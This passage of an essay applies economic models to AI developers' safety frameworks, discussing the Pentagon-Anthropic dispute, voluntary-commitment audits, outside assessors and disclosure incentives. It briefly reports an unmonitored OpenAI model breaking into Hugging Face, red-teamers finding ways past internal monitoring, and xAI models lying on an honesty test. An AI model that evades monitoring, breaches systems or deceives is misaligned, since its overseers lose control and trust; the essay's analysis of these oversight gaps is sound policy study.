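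These studies were about products, and none had participants choose between safety frameworks. They suggest that frameworks have little influence on most purchases, but customers might care more if a sales page compared developers' halting conditions as clearly as their prices.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026, the Pentagon, a very large customer, demanded looser terms from Anthropic in public view. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the background from a later court opinion. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work, but its contracts still barred customers from using Claude to spy on Americans en masse or to wage lethal autonomous warfare. US defence secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon in January to require "any lawful use" language in AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept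 it, and Anthropic refused.

OpenAI then replaced Anthropic in a deal worth up to $200 million, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*. Anthropic's limits were in its contracts, not its safety framework, but the dispute is still relevant to whether developers lose customers by imposing restrictions.

Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer but may have won over part of the public. On 28 February, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often as the day before, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). The same day, Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store, up more than 20 places from 22 February. *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (Invezz, 2026) reports that Claude also became the top free iPhone app in six other countries.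 *Pathways to AGI* (2026) interprets the surge as a sign that Anthropic's principles and commercial interests may be more compatible than critics had assumed.

Very few people uninstall ChatGPT on an ordinary day, so even four times as many may be a small share of its users. The analytics firm Similarweb warned, according to Invezz, that politics might not explain the whole rise in Claude's downloads. 9to5Mac reports that Claude had already entered the top ten on 13 February, after a Super Bowl campaign that drew attention to OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. By June, ChatGPT was still the main assistant for about eight times as many people in Zou's survey as Claude. Many of those who downloaded Claude presumably used the free version. Anthropic would need about 830,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month for a year to bring in $200 million.

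The Pentagon also used powers that an ordinary dissatisfied customer doesn't have. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. The government told other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors not to do business with it.

The courts have disagreed about how far the government may go. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down these wider measures in August but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). She considered the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

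In September, however, an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude in a separate case, by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable for military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October and was still waiting for a decision on 20 November, when Morse (2026) published *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

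A customer that can influence other customers has more power over a developer than its own spending would give it. A developer deciding whether to refuse the Pentagon has to consider the business it might lose from contractors as well as the Pentagon's own contract. The "any lawful use" rule would also make every supplier's military terms alike, simply because one buyer had set them. But the consumers who left ChatGPT wanted the opposite of what the Pentagon wanted. With customers this far apart, two developers could each do well by serving one side, as in Downs's exception for voters clustered at opposite ends of the political spectrum.

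### People who are not customers

Even if competition brought every developer to the median customer's ideal point, that point might be the wrong one, because it leaves out people who aren't customers but could be harmed. A developer with 80 million customers serves about 1 percent of the world's population, so 99 percent of the victims of an AI-assisted pandemic might have had no say in the developer's safety framework.

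Customers have little reason to pay for protection either. A customer who switches to a stricter developer while everyone else stays hardly changes the risk of the pandemic, and so is about as likely to fall ill as before. Customers have more reason to pay for safeguards that protect their own data or keep them out of court, because they get the benefit themselves.

To see how far apart the two levels of safety can be, suppose that raising stringency by 0.01 is always worth 40 cents to the median customer and 30 cents to people who are not customers. The cost to the customer, in refusals, delays and higher prices, rises as the framework gets stricter.

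| Stringency | Cost of the next 0.01 | Benefit to the customer | Benefit to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 cents | 40 cents | 70 cents |
| 0.4 | 40 cents | 40 cents | 70 cents |
| 0.7 | 70 cents | 40 cents | 70 cents |
| 0.9 | 90 cents | 40 cents | 70 cents |

The customer prefers a stringency of 0.4, because any further increase would have more drawbacks than benefits for them. When everyone's interests are counted, increases continue to do more good than harm up to 0.7. But a developer that chose 0.7 would lose the customer to a rival that stayed at 0.4.

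When customers differ, the socially best level is the average of their ideal points plus the benefit to outsiders. For the five customers in the earlier examples, that is 0.48 + 0.30, or 0.78, while the median ideal point is still 0.4. The median customer could want more than the socially best level only if the average were below the median by more than the benefit to outsiders.

The size of that benefit is a guess, and for some safeguards it could be negative. If a model refuses to help a laboratory develop a vaccine, people who never use the model also lose. Customers may also care about strangers. Those who deleted ChatGPT in February apparently objected to what the Pentagon might do to other people. But a customer would have to care a great deal to count outsiders' interests as much as their own, and most buyers in these studies were comparing price, quality and privacy.

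Asking customers and the wider public the same questions about safeguards would help to measure the gap. Zou's survey cannot be used for this because it includes only people who use AI assistants.

For bystanders, the loosest developer's position may also matter more than where most developers stand. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will look for the capable model with the weakest safeguards. If two equally capable developers moved to opposite ends of the scale, as in d'Aspremont and colleagues' model, the strict one would do little to stop that person. Two developers at 0.4 could then be safer for the public than one at 0 and one at 1, though 0.4 would still be looser than the public's interest requires.

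## Safety effort that outsiders cannot see

Two developers at 0.4 are equally safe only if both follow their frameworks. Voters can usually tell from their payslips whether a government has cut income tax as it promised. An AI developer's customers can read its safety framework, but they can't watch its staff test a model or check how much computing power it uses for monitoring.

The Downs prediction is about published commitments, so it could be right even if developers with matching frameworks differed greatly in safety effort, meaning the staff and computing power they devote to reducing risk and the delays and restrictions they accept to reduce it.

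### Hidden action and credence goods

Economists speak of hidden action when one person depends on another's work but cannot observe it. For example, the buyer of a new house can't see whether the electrician connected the wires properly, because plaster covers them. How carefully the electrician works depends on conscience, the chance of an inspection and the fear of later complaints.

Fear of complaints only helps if buyers eventually notice bad work. Michael Darby and Edi Karni pointed out in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) that some qualities stay hidden even after purchase. A shopper can check the colour of a coat before paying and find out how a tin of fish tastes by eating it. But a patient whose surgeon has removed an appendix usually can't tell whether the operation was necessary. Economists now use the term credence goods for products and services whose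 quality buyers have to take on trust.

Protection against rare disasters is a credence good too. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.5 percent chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe, and a careless one has a 2 percent chance. The careful developer then has a 97.5 percent chance of getting through five years without contributing to one, and the careless developer has a 90.4 percent chance. A customer who initially thought a developer was equally likely to be careful or careless would, after five quiet years, put the chance that it was careful at 52 percent. These rates are invented, but with any rates this low, customers would learn very little from a few quiet years.

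Darby and Karni also noted that customers often buy the diagnosis and the repair from the same seller, which gives a garage a reason to report faults that aren't there. An AI developer also does both jobs, since it judges how dangerous its model is and then supplies the safeguards. But it pays for the safeguards itself, so it has a reason to understate the danger.

### A model of hidden effort

A small model, which is only illustrative, shows how frameworks can converge while effort does not. Changing the text of a framework costs almost nothing, so both developers publish whatever text attracts the most customers, and the two texts are identical. Effort, e, costs ke²/2, which means that each extra unit costs more than the last. Outsiders see only a share λ of the effort and reward each unit they see at a rate B, for example by buying more. The developer also has its own concern about safety,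 θ, which is how much it values a unit of effort regardless of who sees it. Its total payoff from effort is

Bλe + θe − ke²/2

Another unit of effort brings in Bλ + θ and costs ke. The developer stops when the two are equal, at

e = (Bλ + θ)/k

If B and k are both 1 and outsiders see a tenth of the effort, a developer whose own concern is 0.6 makes an effort of 0.7, and one whose concern is 0.1 makes an effort of 0.2. The first makes 3.5 times as much effort as the second, even though their commitments have the same text. The table shows what happens as outsiders see more of the effort.

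| Share of effort outsiders see | Effort if θ is 0.6 | Effort if θ is 0.1 | Actual gap | Gap outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

More visibility raises both developers' efforts by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at 0.5, although the less concerned developer goes from under a third of the other's effort to over two thirds. Complete transparency would mainly make both developers safer and let customers tell them apart, but it would not make them equally safe.

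This result depends on outsiders rewarding every unit of effort equally. Suppose instead that they saw all effort but rewarded it only up to a pass mark of 1. Both developers would then stop at 1. Another unit there costs 1, and it would be worth 1.6 to one developer and 1.1 to the other just below the mark, but only 0.6 and 0.1 just above it. A pass mark can therefore make effort converge, but only if outsiders can see whether developers reach it. If outsiders saw only a tenth of the effort, the developers would stay at 0.7 and 0.2, and the pass mark would make no difference.

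The model also treats the visible share as fixed, but a real developer can choose which work to do. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a worker has several tasks, stronger rewards for the measurable ones can draw effort away from the others. A developer that wanted good publicity could hire people to write detailed reports and leave its security team short of staff.

### Sixteen companies with the same promises

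The best real-world test of the model would use a group of companies that had all made the same promises. The White House created such a group in July 2023, when it persuaded seven AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to have people try to make their AI models misbehave, to protect model weights from theft and to report what their models can do.

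Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average was 53 percent. The companies had signed essentially the same text, so differences in wording cannot explain the 70-point gap.

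Differences in effort may not explain all of it either. Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for part of a commitment only if they found a public document showing that the company had kept that part, and the companies had not promised to publish most of that evidence. Apple also had only five months to act. In the model's terms, the audit measured λe, the visible effort. A company that made an effort of 0.8 and showed a quarter of it would score the same as one that made an effort of 0.2 and showed all of it.

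The problem is worst for the security of model weights, where the average score was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of the 11 may have had good security but kept it quiet to avoid helping thieves. Others barely develop models of their own, so the commitment hardly applied to them.

The six highest scores, all at least 60 percent, went to the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The closest rivals therefore had more similar scores than the whole group of 16. Competition could have caused this, but these companies also have more staff to write reports than most of the others, and the White House wrote the commitments with developers like them in mind.

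### Grades for conduct

Ratings of framework texts, such as SaferAI's, do not assess whether companies follow the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index does, using grades from seven experts who reviewed nine companies on evidence including test results, incidents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

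The leading three did better on openness than on preparation for the most dangerous systems.

| Developer | Information sharing | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | B- | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | B- | C | D |

The last column covers companies' plans, research and internal controls for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The grades in each column are fairly close together, which suggests that the three companies are about as similar in preparation as in openness, though their grades for preparation are much lower. The institute also concluded that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. It called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

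However, hidden effort is hard to measure with the index too. The Future of Life Institute can't assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. It also acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies do report and has to assume that they are telling the truth. A company that exaggerated its safeguards might therefore get a better grade than an honest one.

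Outsiders can see some departures from a framework. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several found by the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks AI companies' policies. In August 2025, xAI's framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, the company released a coding model that had lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later xAI model lied 49 percent of the time, just under the limit.

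The other cases are less clear. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model that it rated High for cyberattacks. Critics said OpenAI's framework then required safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. The same month, Google released an update that more than doubled its model's score on a reasoning test, but Google relied on risk evaluations of the earlier model. When the Midas Project asked about this, Google said it had run additional evaluations and the update was safe to launch.

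As Gallagher points out, no independent body can settle such disputes before a release. The xAI case is the easiest to judge because the company had committed to a number on a named test. This gives developers a reason to prefer vague commitments, because if outsiders can't see most of a developer's effort, the developer gets little credit for keeping a precise promise but is obviously at fault when it breaks one.

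### What reviewers found inside

People with access to a company's private information can sometimes tell whether the public evidence is misleading. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR reviewed an internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

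That last finding matters most here because outsiders who relied on the public version would have overestimated Anthropic's safety effort. But the review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues based it entirely on Anthropic's own internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, although it did neither. A developer determined to mislead its reviewers might have left the worst examples out of the internal report as well.

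Anthropic did disclose some failures. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz lists among the report's topics a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

OpenAI had a more serious failure of this kind before the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its monitoring had not been running on the model that broke in. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

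OpenAI then introduced monitoring that examines every token (a word or part of a word) and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. It takes about a fifth more computing power, so a company that trains models around the clock could save a great deal by leaving it off. Its customers would not notice until something went wrong.

OpenAI's explanation also reveals a weakness in the model of hidden effort, which assumes that developers choose their effort knowingly. If Pachocki is right, the company misjudged the danger rather than deliberately saving money, so greater rewards for effort might not have prevented the mistake. But outsiders would find it hard to tell an honest mistake from a convenient one, because either could leave the monitoring off.

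Even active monitoring may not work well. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's internal monitoring and found a number of new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week exercise at Anthropic, published in March, also found several. A customer who learned that both companies monitored their models would still not know whose monitoring was harder to evade.

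### The chemical industry's Responsible Care code

The chemical industry has already tried common safety commitments without outside checks. After a 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, American chemical manufacturers adopted a code called Responsible Care, which their trade association required every member to accept. The code's topics included preventing pollution, preparing for emergencies and talking to people who lived near the plants. In its early years, members assessed their own compliance, and the code had no explicit penalties for those that fell short.

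Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the effect of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government to compare members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They found no evidence that members improved faster, and if anything, members improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to join.

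The model of hidden effort can explain this. Companies with bad records and well-known names had the most to gain from looking responsible, and signing the code gave them some of that benefit even if they changed nothing at their plants. A member that cut its emissions shared the credit with every other member, since the public tended to judge the industry as a whole. Frontier developers may face the same problem if an accident at one damages trust in all of them.

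King and Lenox could test the code only because the law made the plants report their emissions. Nobody publishes comparable figures on how many staff AI developers assign to safety or how often their monitoring is switched off. Safety effort in AI is therefore harder to check than pollution was in 1990, and a common safety framework might affect it even less than the code affected pollution. However, a few AI developers have let outsiders examine their work, which chemical companies did not have to do until their trade association began to require outside certification, some years after the code was introduced.

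### When silence is bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately gave a reason for optimism in 1981. A company with good news will want to publish it, so customers should suspect any company that stays silent. If they do, every company except the worst has a reason to disclose.

Suppose five developers make safety efforts of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Customers know these five numbers but can't see which developer each belongs to. They assume that any developer still silent about its effort makes the average effort of all those still silent.

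| Step | Silent developers | What customers assume about them | Who then discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Nobody needs to |

By the last step, customers know every developer's effort, even though no developer was forced to reveal it. If the same happened in AI, λ would rise to 1, and the earlier model would predict that all developers put in more effort, though still in unequal amounts.

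The argument works only if customers can verify developers' claims. A developer may stay silent, but it must not be able to lie without being caught. If the developer at 0.1 could announce an effort of 0.9 and nobody could check, customers would have to ignore all such announcements, including true ones. Outsiders cannot check a claim like "We take safety seriously." A safety framework is slightly better, because they can check that the company has published it, though not that its staff follow it.

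Developers must also lose little by disclosing. If publishing the evidence gave away secrets worth 0.15 to a developer, the one with effort of 0.3 would stay silent at the third step, because disclosure would raise customers' estimate of its effort by only 0.1, from 0.2 to 0.3. AI developers do worry about giving away secrets. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the stated purpose was to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. A company could make the same cuts for that reason even if it had nothing embarrassing to hide.

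Customers also have to notice when a company discloses nothing, and know that it has something to disclose. A developer may not mention weaknesses in its monitoring because it has never looked for them, and OpenAI seems not to have known how much its unmonitored model could do. Even when the facts are simple, buyers may not be suspicious enough. Alan Mathios studied American supermarkets before and after a law made nutrition labels compulsory. Before the law, low-fat salad dressings had labels and many fattier ones didn't, so shoppers could have guessed that a dressing without a label was probably fatty. But sales of the fattiest dressings fell once the law required labels, which suggests that many shoppers hadn't guessed.

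Expert raters are more suspicious than shoppers. Wang and colleagues treated missing evidence as a failure, and 11 companies still left their model security scores at zero. In 2026, xAI did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time since the index's first edition, and its overall grade fell from D to F. The institute did not attribute the fall to the missing answers, but its complaints about xAI included finding no evidence of a meaningful safety team. If xAI has such a team, its silence hurt it in this ranking.

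A developer that cannot show its effort might instead try to show how much it cares, because outsiders who knew θ could work out the effort from the formula. In October 2026, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered criticism from the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin by listing commercially very costly steps Anthropic had taken for safety in the previous year. The list included strict filters on biology, a delayed model and the dispute with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced the company to act as it did. Calvin had also made a list, which included a weakened safety framework and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Sacrifices are better evidence of concern than words are, but people can disagree about why a company made them.

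### Assessors inside the company

Developers could let outsiders verify their claims. METR already evaluates models for several companies, but often on restrictive terms. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published (METR 2026). Readers of such a report can't rule out that the company would have blocked a less favorable one.

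In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's promise to outside evaluators by offering them "employee-like access" too. The two companies' promises converged very quickly, as the Downs prediction would suggest, but OpenAI has so far provided much less access than it promised. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would examine its work from the inside. The table draws on their announcements and on the terms that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

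| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control of them, and whether OpenAI would notice | It may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or other evidence establishes it |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | The first phase covers only that run |
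| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx values talking to employees because they can point out what assessors have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

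The publication terms are stronger than this criticism might suggest. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and may publicly describe the limits on its work. Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and it is taking no payment from OpenAI for its six-week pilot.

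An assessor's right to report refusals may matter as much as the access itself. In Grossman and Milgrom's argument, customers infer that a silent company is hiding something bad only if they notice the silence. They would not normally learn that a developer had refused to show someone its monitoring records. If an assessor can report the refusal, customers can draw that inference, so a developer with good records has a reason to share them.

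Other terms keep important work out of public view. Transluce will study at least one internal model, but its public findings can cover only released ones. The model in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased, so if Transluce found a similar danger during its pilot, it could tell OpenAI's board but not the public. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The delay is sensible when a report could help an attacker, but it also means customers learn about weaknesses late.

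Deeper access doesn't necessarily let the public see more. METR published a fairly light review in October, and Anthropic removed nothing from it. In November, after examining much more closely how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR had to withhold most of its best evidence. It could still publish its main conclusions, including one that was awkward for Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

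A reader who cannot see the evidence has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR does not profit from selling the models, but METR's care is then a credence good, since the reader cannot verify it either. Assessors also depend on developers for access. Transluce hopes to do a broader assessment in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not yet agreed on the terms, so Transluce has some reason to maintain a good relationship with the company.

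Outside assessors can still increase effort that customers never see, if people with power over the company do see it. Transluce will give its full findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the committee rewards good work and penalises neglect, OpenAI has a reason to make more effort even though λ is no higher for its customers. How much more would depend on what the committee wanted, and the median customer has no vote on the committee.

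## Developers with their own aims and revisable promises

Downs assumed that party leaders want office and have no policy views of their own, so they adopt whatever wins. A board committee that wanted more safety than the company's customers do would break this assumption. Downs also assumed that the winner does what it announced. The two assumptions support each other, because leaders with no views have no reason to break a promise once in office, but leaders who dislike the programme they won on may be tempted to drop it.

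### Rivals that care about policy

Political scientists call candidates policy-motivated if they care which policy results from a contest as well as who wins it. Wittman (1983), in *Candidate Motivation*, modelled two such candidates and found that recent election studies fitted the model better than Downs's. Two years later, Randall Calvert showed that caring about policy makes no difference if both candidates know exactly where the median voter is.

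Candidates have to win to get any of what they want. Suppose two AI developers know that the median chooser prefers a standard of 0.5, and the winner's safety framework becomes the standard for the whole industry. One developer wants a strict standard of 1 and the other wants a lax standard of 0. If the strict developer holds out for 0.7 and its rival offers 0.4, the rival wins and the standard is 0.4. The strict developer would do better to offer 0.55 and win. Its rival can then win with 0.46, and they keep moving closer to the median until both offer 0.5. Each gives up a position it believes in because holding out for it would let the other set the standard.

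Uncertainty about the median changes this. Suppose the median is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and the loose developer takes a position of 0.4. The table shows what the strict developer can expect at each position it might take.

| Strict developer's position | Its chance of winning | Average standard that results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Tie | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.475 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 0.5 |
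| 0.7 | 25% | 0.475 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0.4 |

The strict developer does best at 0.6. Moving to 0.5 would make it more likely to win, but it would win with a framework it likes less.

More generally, let the median be equally likely to lie anywhere from 0.5 − b to 0.5 + b, with the loose developer at x and the strict one at y. The strict developer wins if the median is above the midpoint between them, which happens with probability (0.5 + b − (x + y)/2)/(2b). Winning raises the standard by y − x. The probability of winning times this gain is largest when y is 0.5 + b, and by the same reasoning the loose developer chooses 0.5 − b. The strict and loose developers therefore stand at 0.6 and 0.4 when b is 0.1, and both return to the median when b is zero.

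The developers' ideal points do not appear in these answers. Each developer's dissatisfaction grows in proportion to the distance from its ideal point, so one that wanted a standard of 0.8 would also choose 0.6.

Wittman's candidates also value winning for its own sake. If winning is worth as much to each developer as a change of w in the standard, the gap between them shrinks from 2b to 2b − w. When b and w are both 0.1, the developers choose 0.45 and 0.55, and once w reaches 0.2 they both choose the median. A developer can therefore care sincerely about safety and still adopt the same framework as a rival that doesn't, either because it knows what choosers want or because it cares even more about winning.

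AI developers get poor feedback about what customers think of their frameworks, so b may be large, which would keep the frameworks of policy-motivated developers far apart. But the model assumes that only the winner's policy takes effect, as in an election, whereas an AI developer with a fifth of the market still applies its own framework to its own models. The model fits better when winning gives a developer influence over everyone, for instance if legislators copy the leading company's framework.

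### Close elections

David Lee, Enrico Moretti and Matthew Butler tested whether winning candidates adopt the median position in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* (2004). They compared US House districts that a Democrat had barely won with districts that a Republican had barely won. The winner of such a close race is nearly random, so the two groups of districts should have similar voters. The Democrats scored about 48 points higher on a 0-to-100 scale of how liberally members vote, whereas the gap would have been small if both candidates in each race had moved to the median.

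The three economists also checked whether candidates shift when their chances change. A party that barely wins a seat is about 48 percentage points more likely to win it next time than a party that barely loses it. If a stronger opponent forces a candidate to compromise, this advantage should move both candidates' positions. In the next Congress, the districts that had barely elected a Democrat scored about 21 points higher than the others. Their greater chance of electing a Democrat again accounts for all of that difference, since 48 percent of the 48-point gap between the parties' scores is about 23 points. Voters chose between the two parties' policies but did not bring them closer together.

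Close contests did not make the winners centrists, but their own convictions may not be what kept their positions apart. Members of Congress also answer to party leaders and to the activists who vote in primaries.

Competition doesn't necessarily remove policy-motivated candidates, either. *Political Motivations* (Callander 2008) models elections between candidates who may care about office or about policy, and includes what they do after winning. Those who care only about office have an advantage, but policy-motivated candidates still win a significant share of elections.

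### What developers seem to want

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and help choose its board. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, according to Anthropic's record of policy changes (2026).

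In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the document Anthropic filed in October, before selling shares to the public, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders will largely run the company until enough of them leave. Their control protects the company's aims from shareholders if they care about safety, but the trust probably can't stop them if they mostly want to win.

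In the filing, Anthropic also warns investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies have to list their risks in these documents, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic wants. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

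Sacrifices are better evidence. When Amodei answered Nathan Calvin's criticism in October, he also listed Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies based in China, its support for California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, and its giving 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei acknowledged someone could find an ulterior motive for each.

One such motive is hiring. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic. Amodei writes that those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. A developer that cared only about winning would also want a reputation that attracts scarce researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out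 that applicants have a reason to praise Anthropic's practices to seem a good fit, so rivals may overestimate what the reputation is worth.

Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model, announced on 30 November, is also open to both readings. Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But the company's shares jumped on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), and if investors reward delays, a company interested only in money would delay too.

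Share prices move for many reasons, though, and Anthropic could not have counted on this reaction. It had also gone further than it had led investors to expect. Mowshowitz took the October filing to mean that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

A developer could also have strong aims that have little to do with a strict framework. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's behaviour that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead to do safety research. In CA23's account, Anthropic would then finish building far more powerful AI and gamble on using it for a "pivotal act", a single decisive step to make the world safe. CA23 considers this plan deeply flawed. A company following it would be policy-motivated, but might accept a looser framework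 now to be ahead later.

The evidence makes it hard to believe that Anthropic cares only about winning. But it does not show how much Anthropic would give up for safety if it expected to lose its place at the frontier, and in the model that amount determines whether rivals' safety commitments converge.

### Promises against a developer's own interest

If developers have aims of their own, choosers have to ask whether those developers will keep a promise that conflicts with their aims. Alberto Alesina's *Credibility and Policy Convergence in a Two-Party System with Rational Voters* (1988) analyses this problem for political parties. A party whose ideal policy is 0 might promise 0.5 to attract the median voter. If there is only one election, it can carry out 0 after winning. Voters can foresee this, so they ignore the promise. The same is true of the other party, so whichever party wins carries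 out its own ideal policy, however moderate its programme.

When the same parties interact repeatedly, a promise can become believable because breaking it has consequences later. Suppose two developers with ideal points at 0 and 1 are equally likely to win each round, and each one's loss is the square of the distance between the winner's policy and its own ideal. If the winner always sets policy at 0.5, each developer's loss is 0.25 per round. If the winner always sets policy at its own ideal, its loss is 0 and the other developer's is 1, so each averages a loss of 0.5 per round.

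A winner that breaks its promise therefore saves 0.25 now. But if its rival then stops compromising too, the promise-breaker loses an extra 0.25 on average in every later round. Whether breaking the promise is worthwhile depends on how much the developer values the next round compared with this one. The table shows how close together the two developers can stay without either wanting to cheat.

| Value of the next round, relative to this one | Loose developer | Strict developer |
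|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the middle rows, the developers converge only partly. A promise to go all the way to 0.5 would not be credible, but a promise of a smaller compromise is, because a developer would gain less by breaking it.

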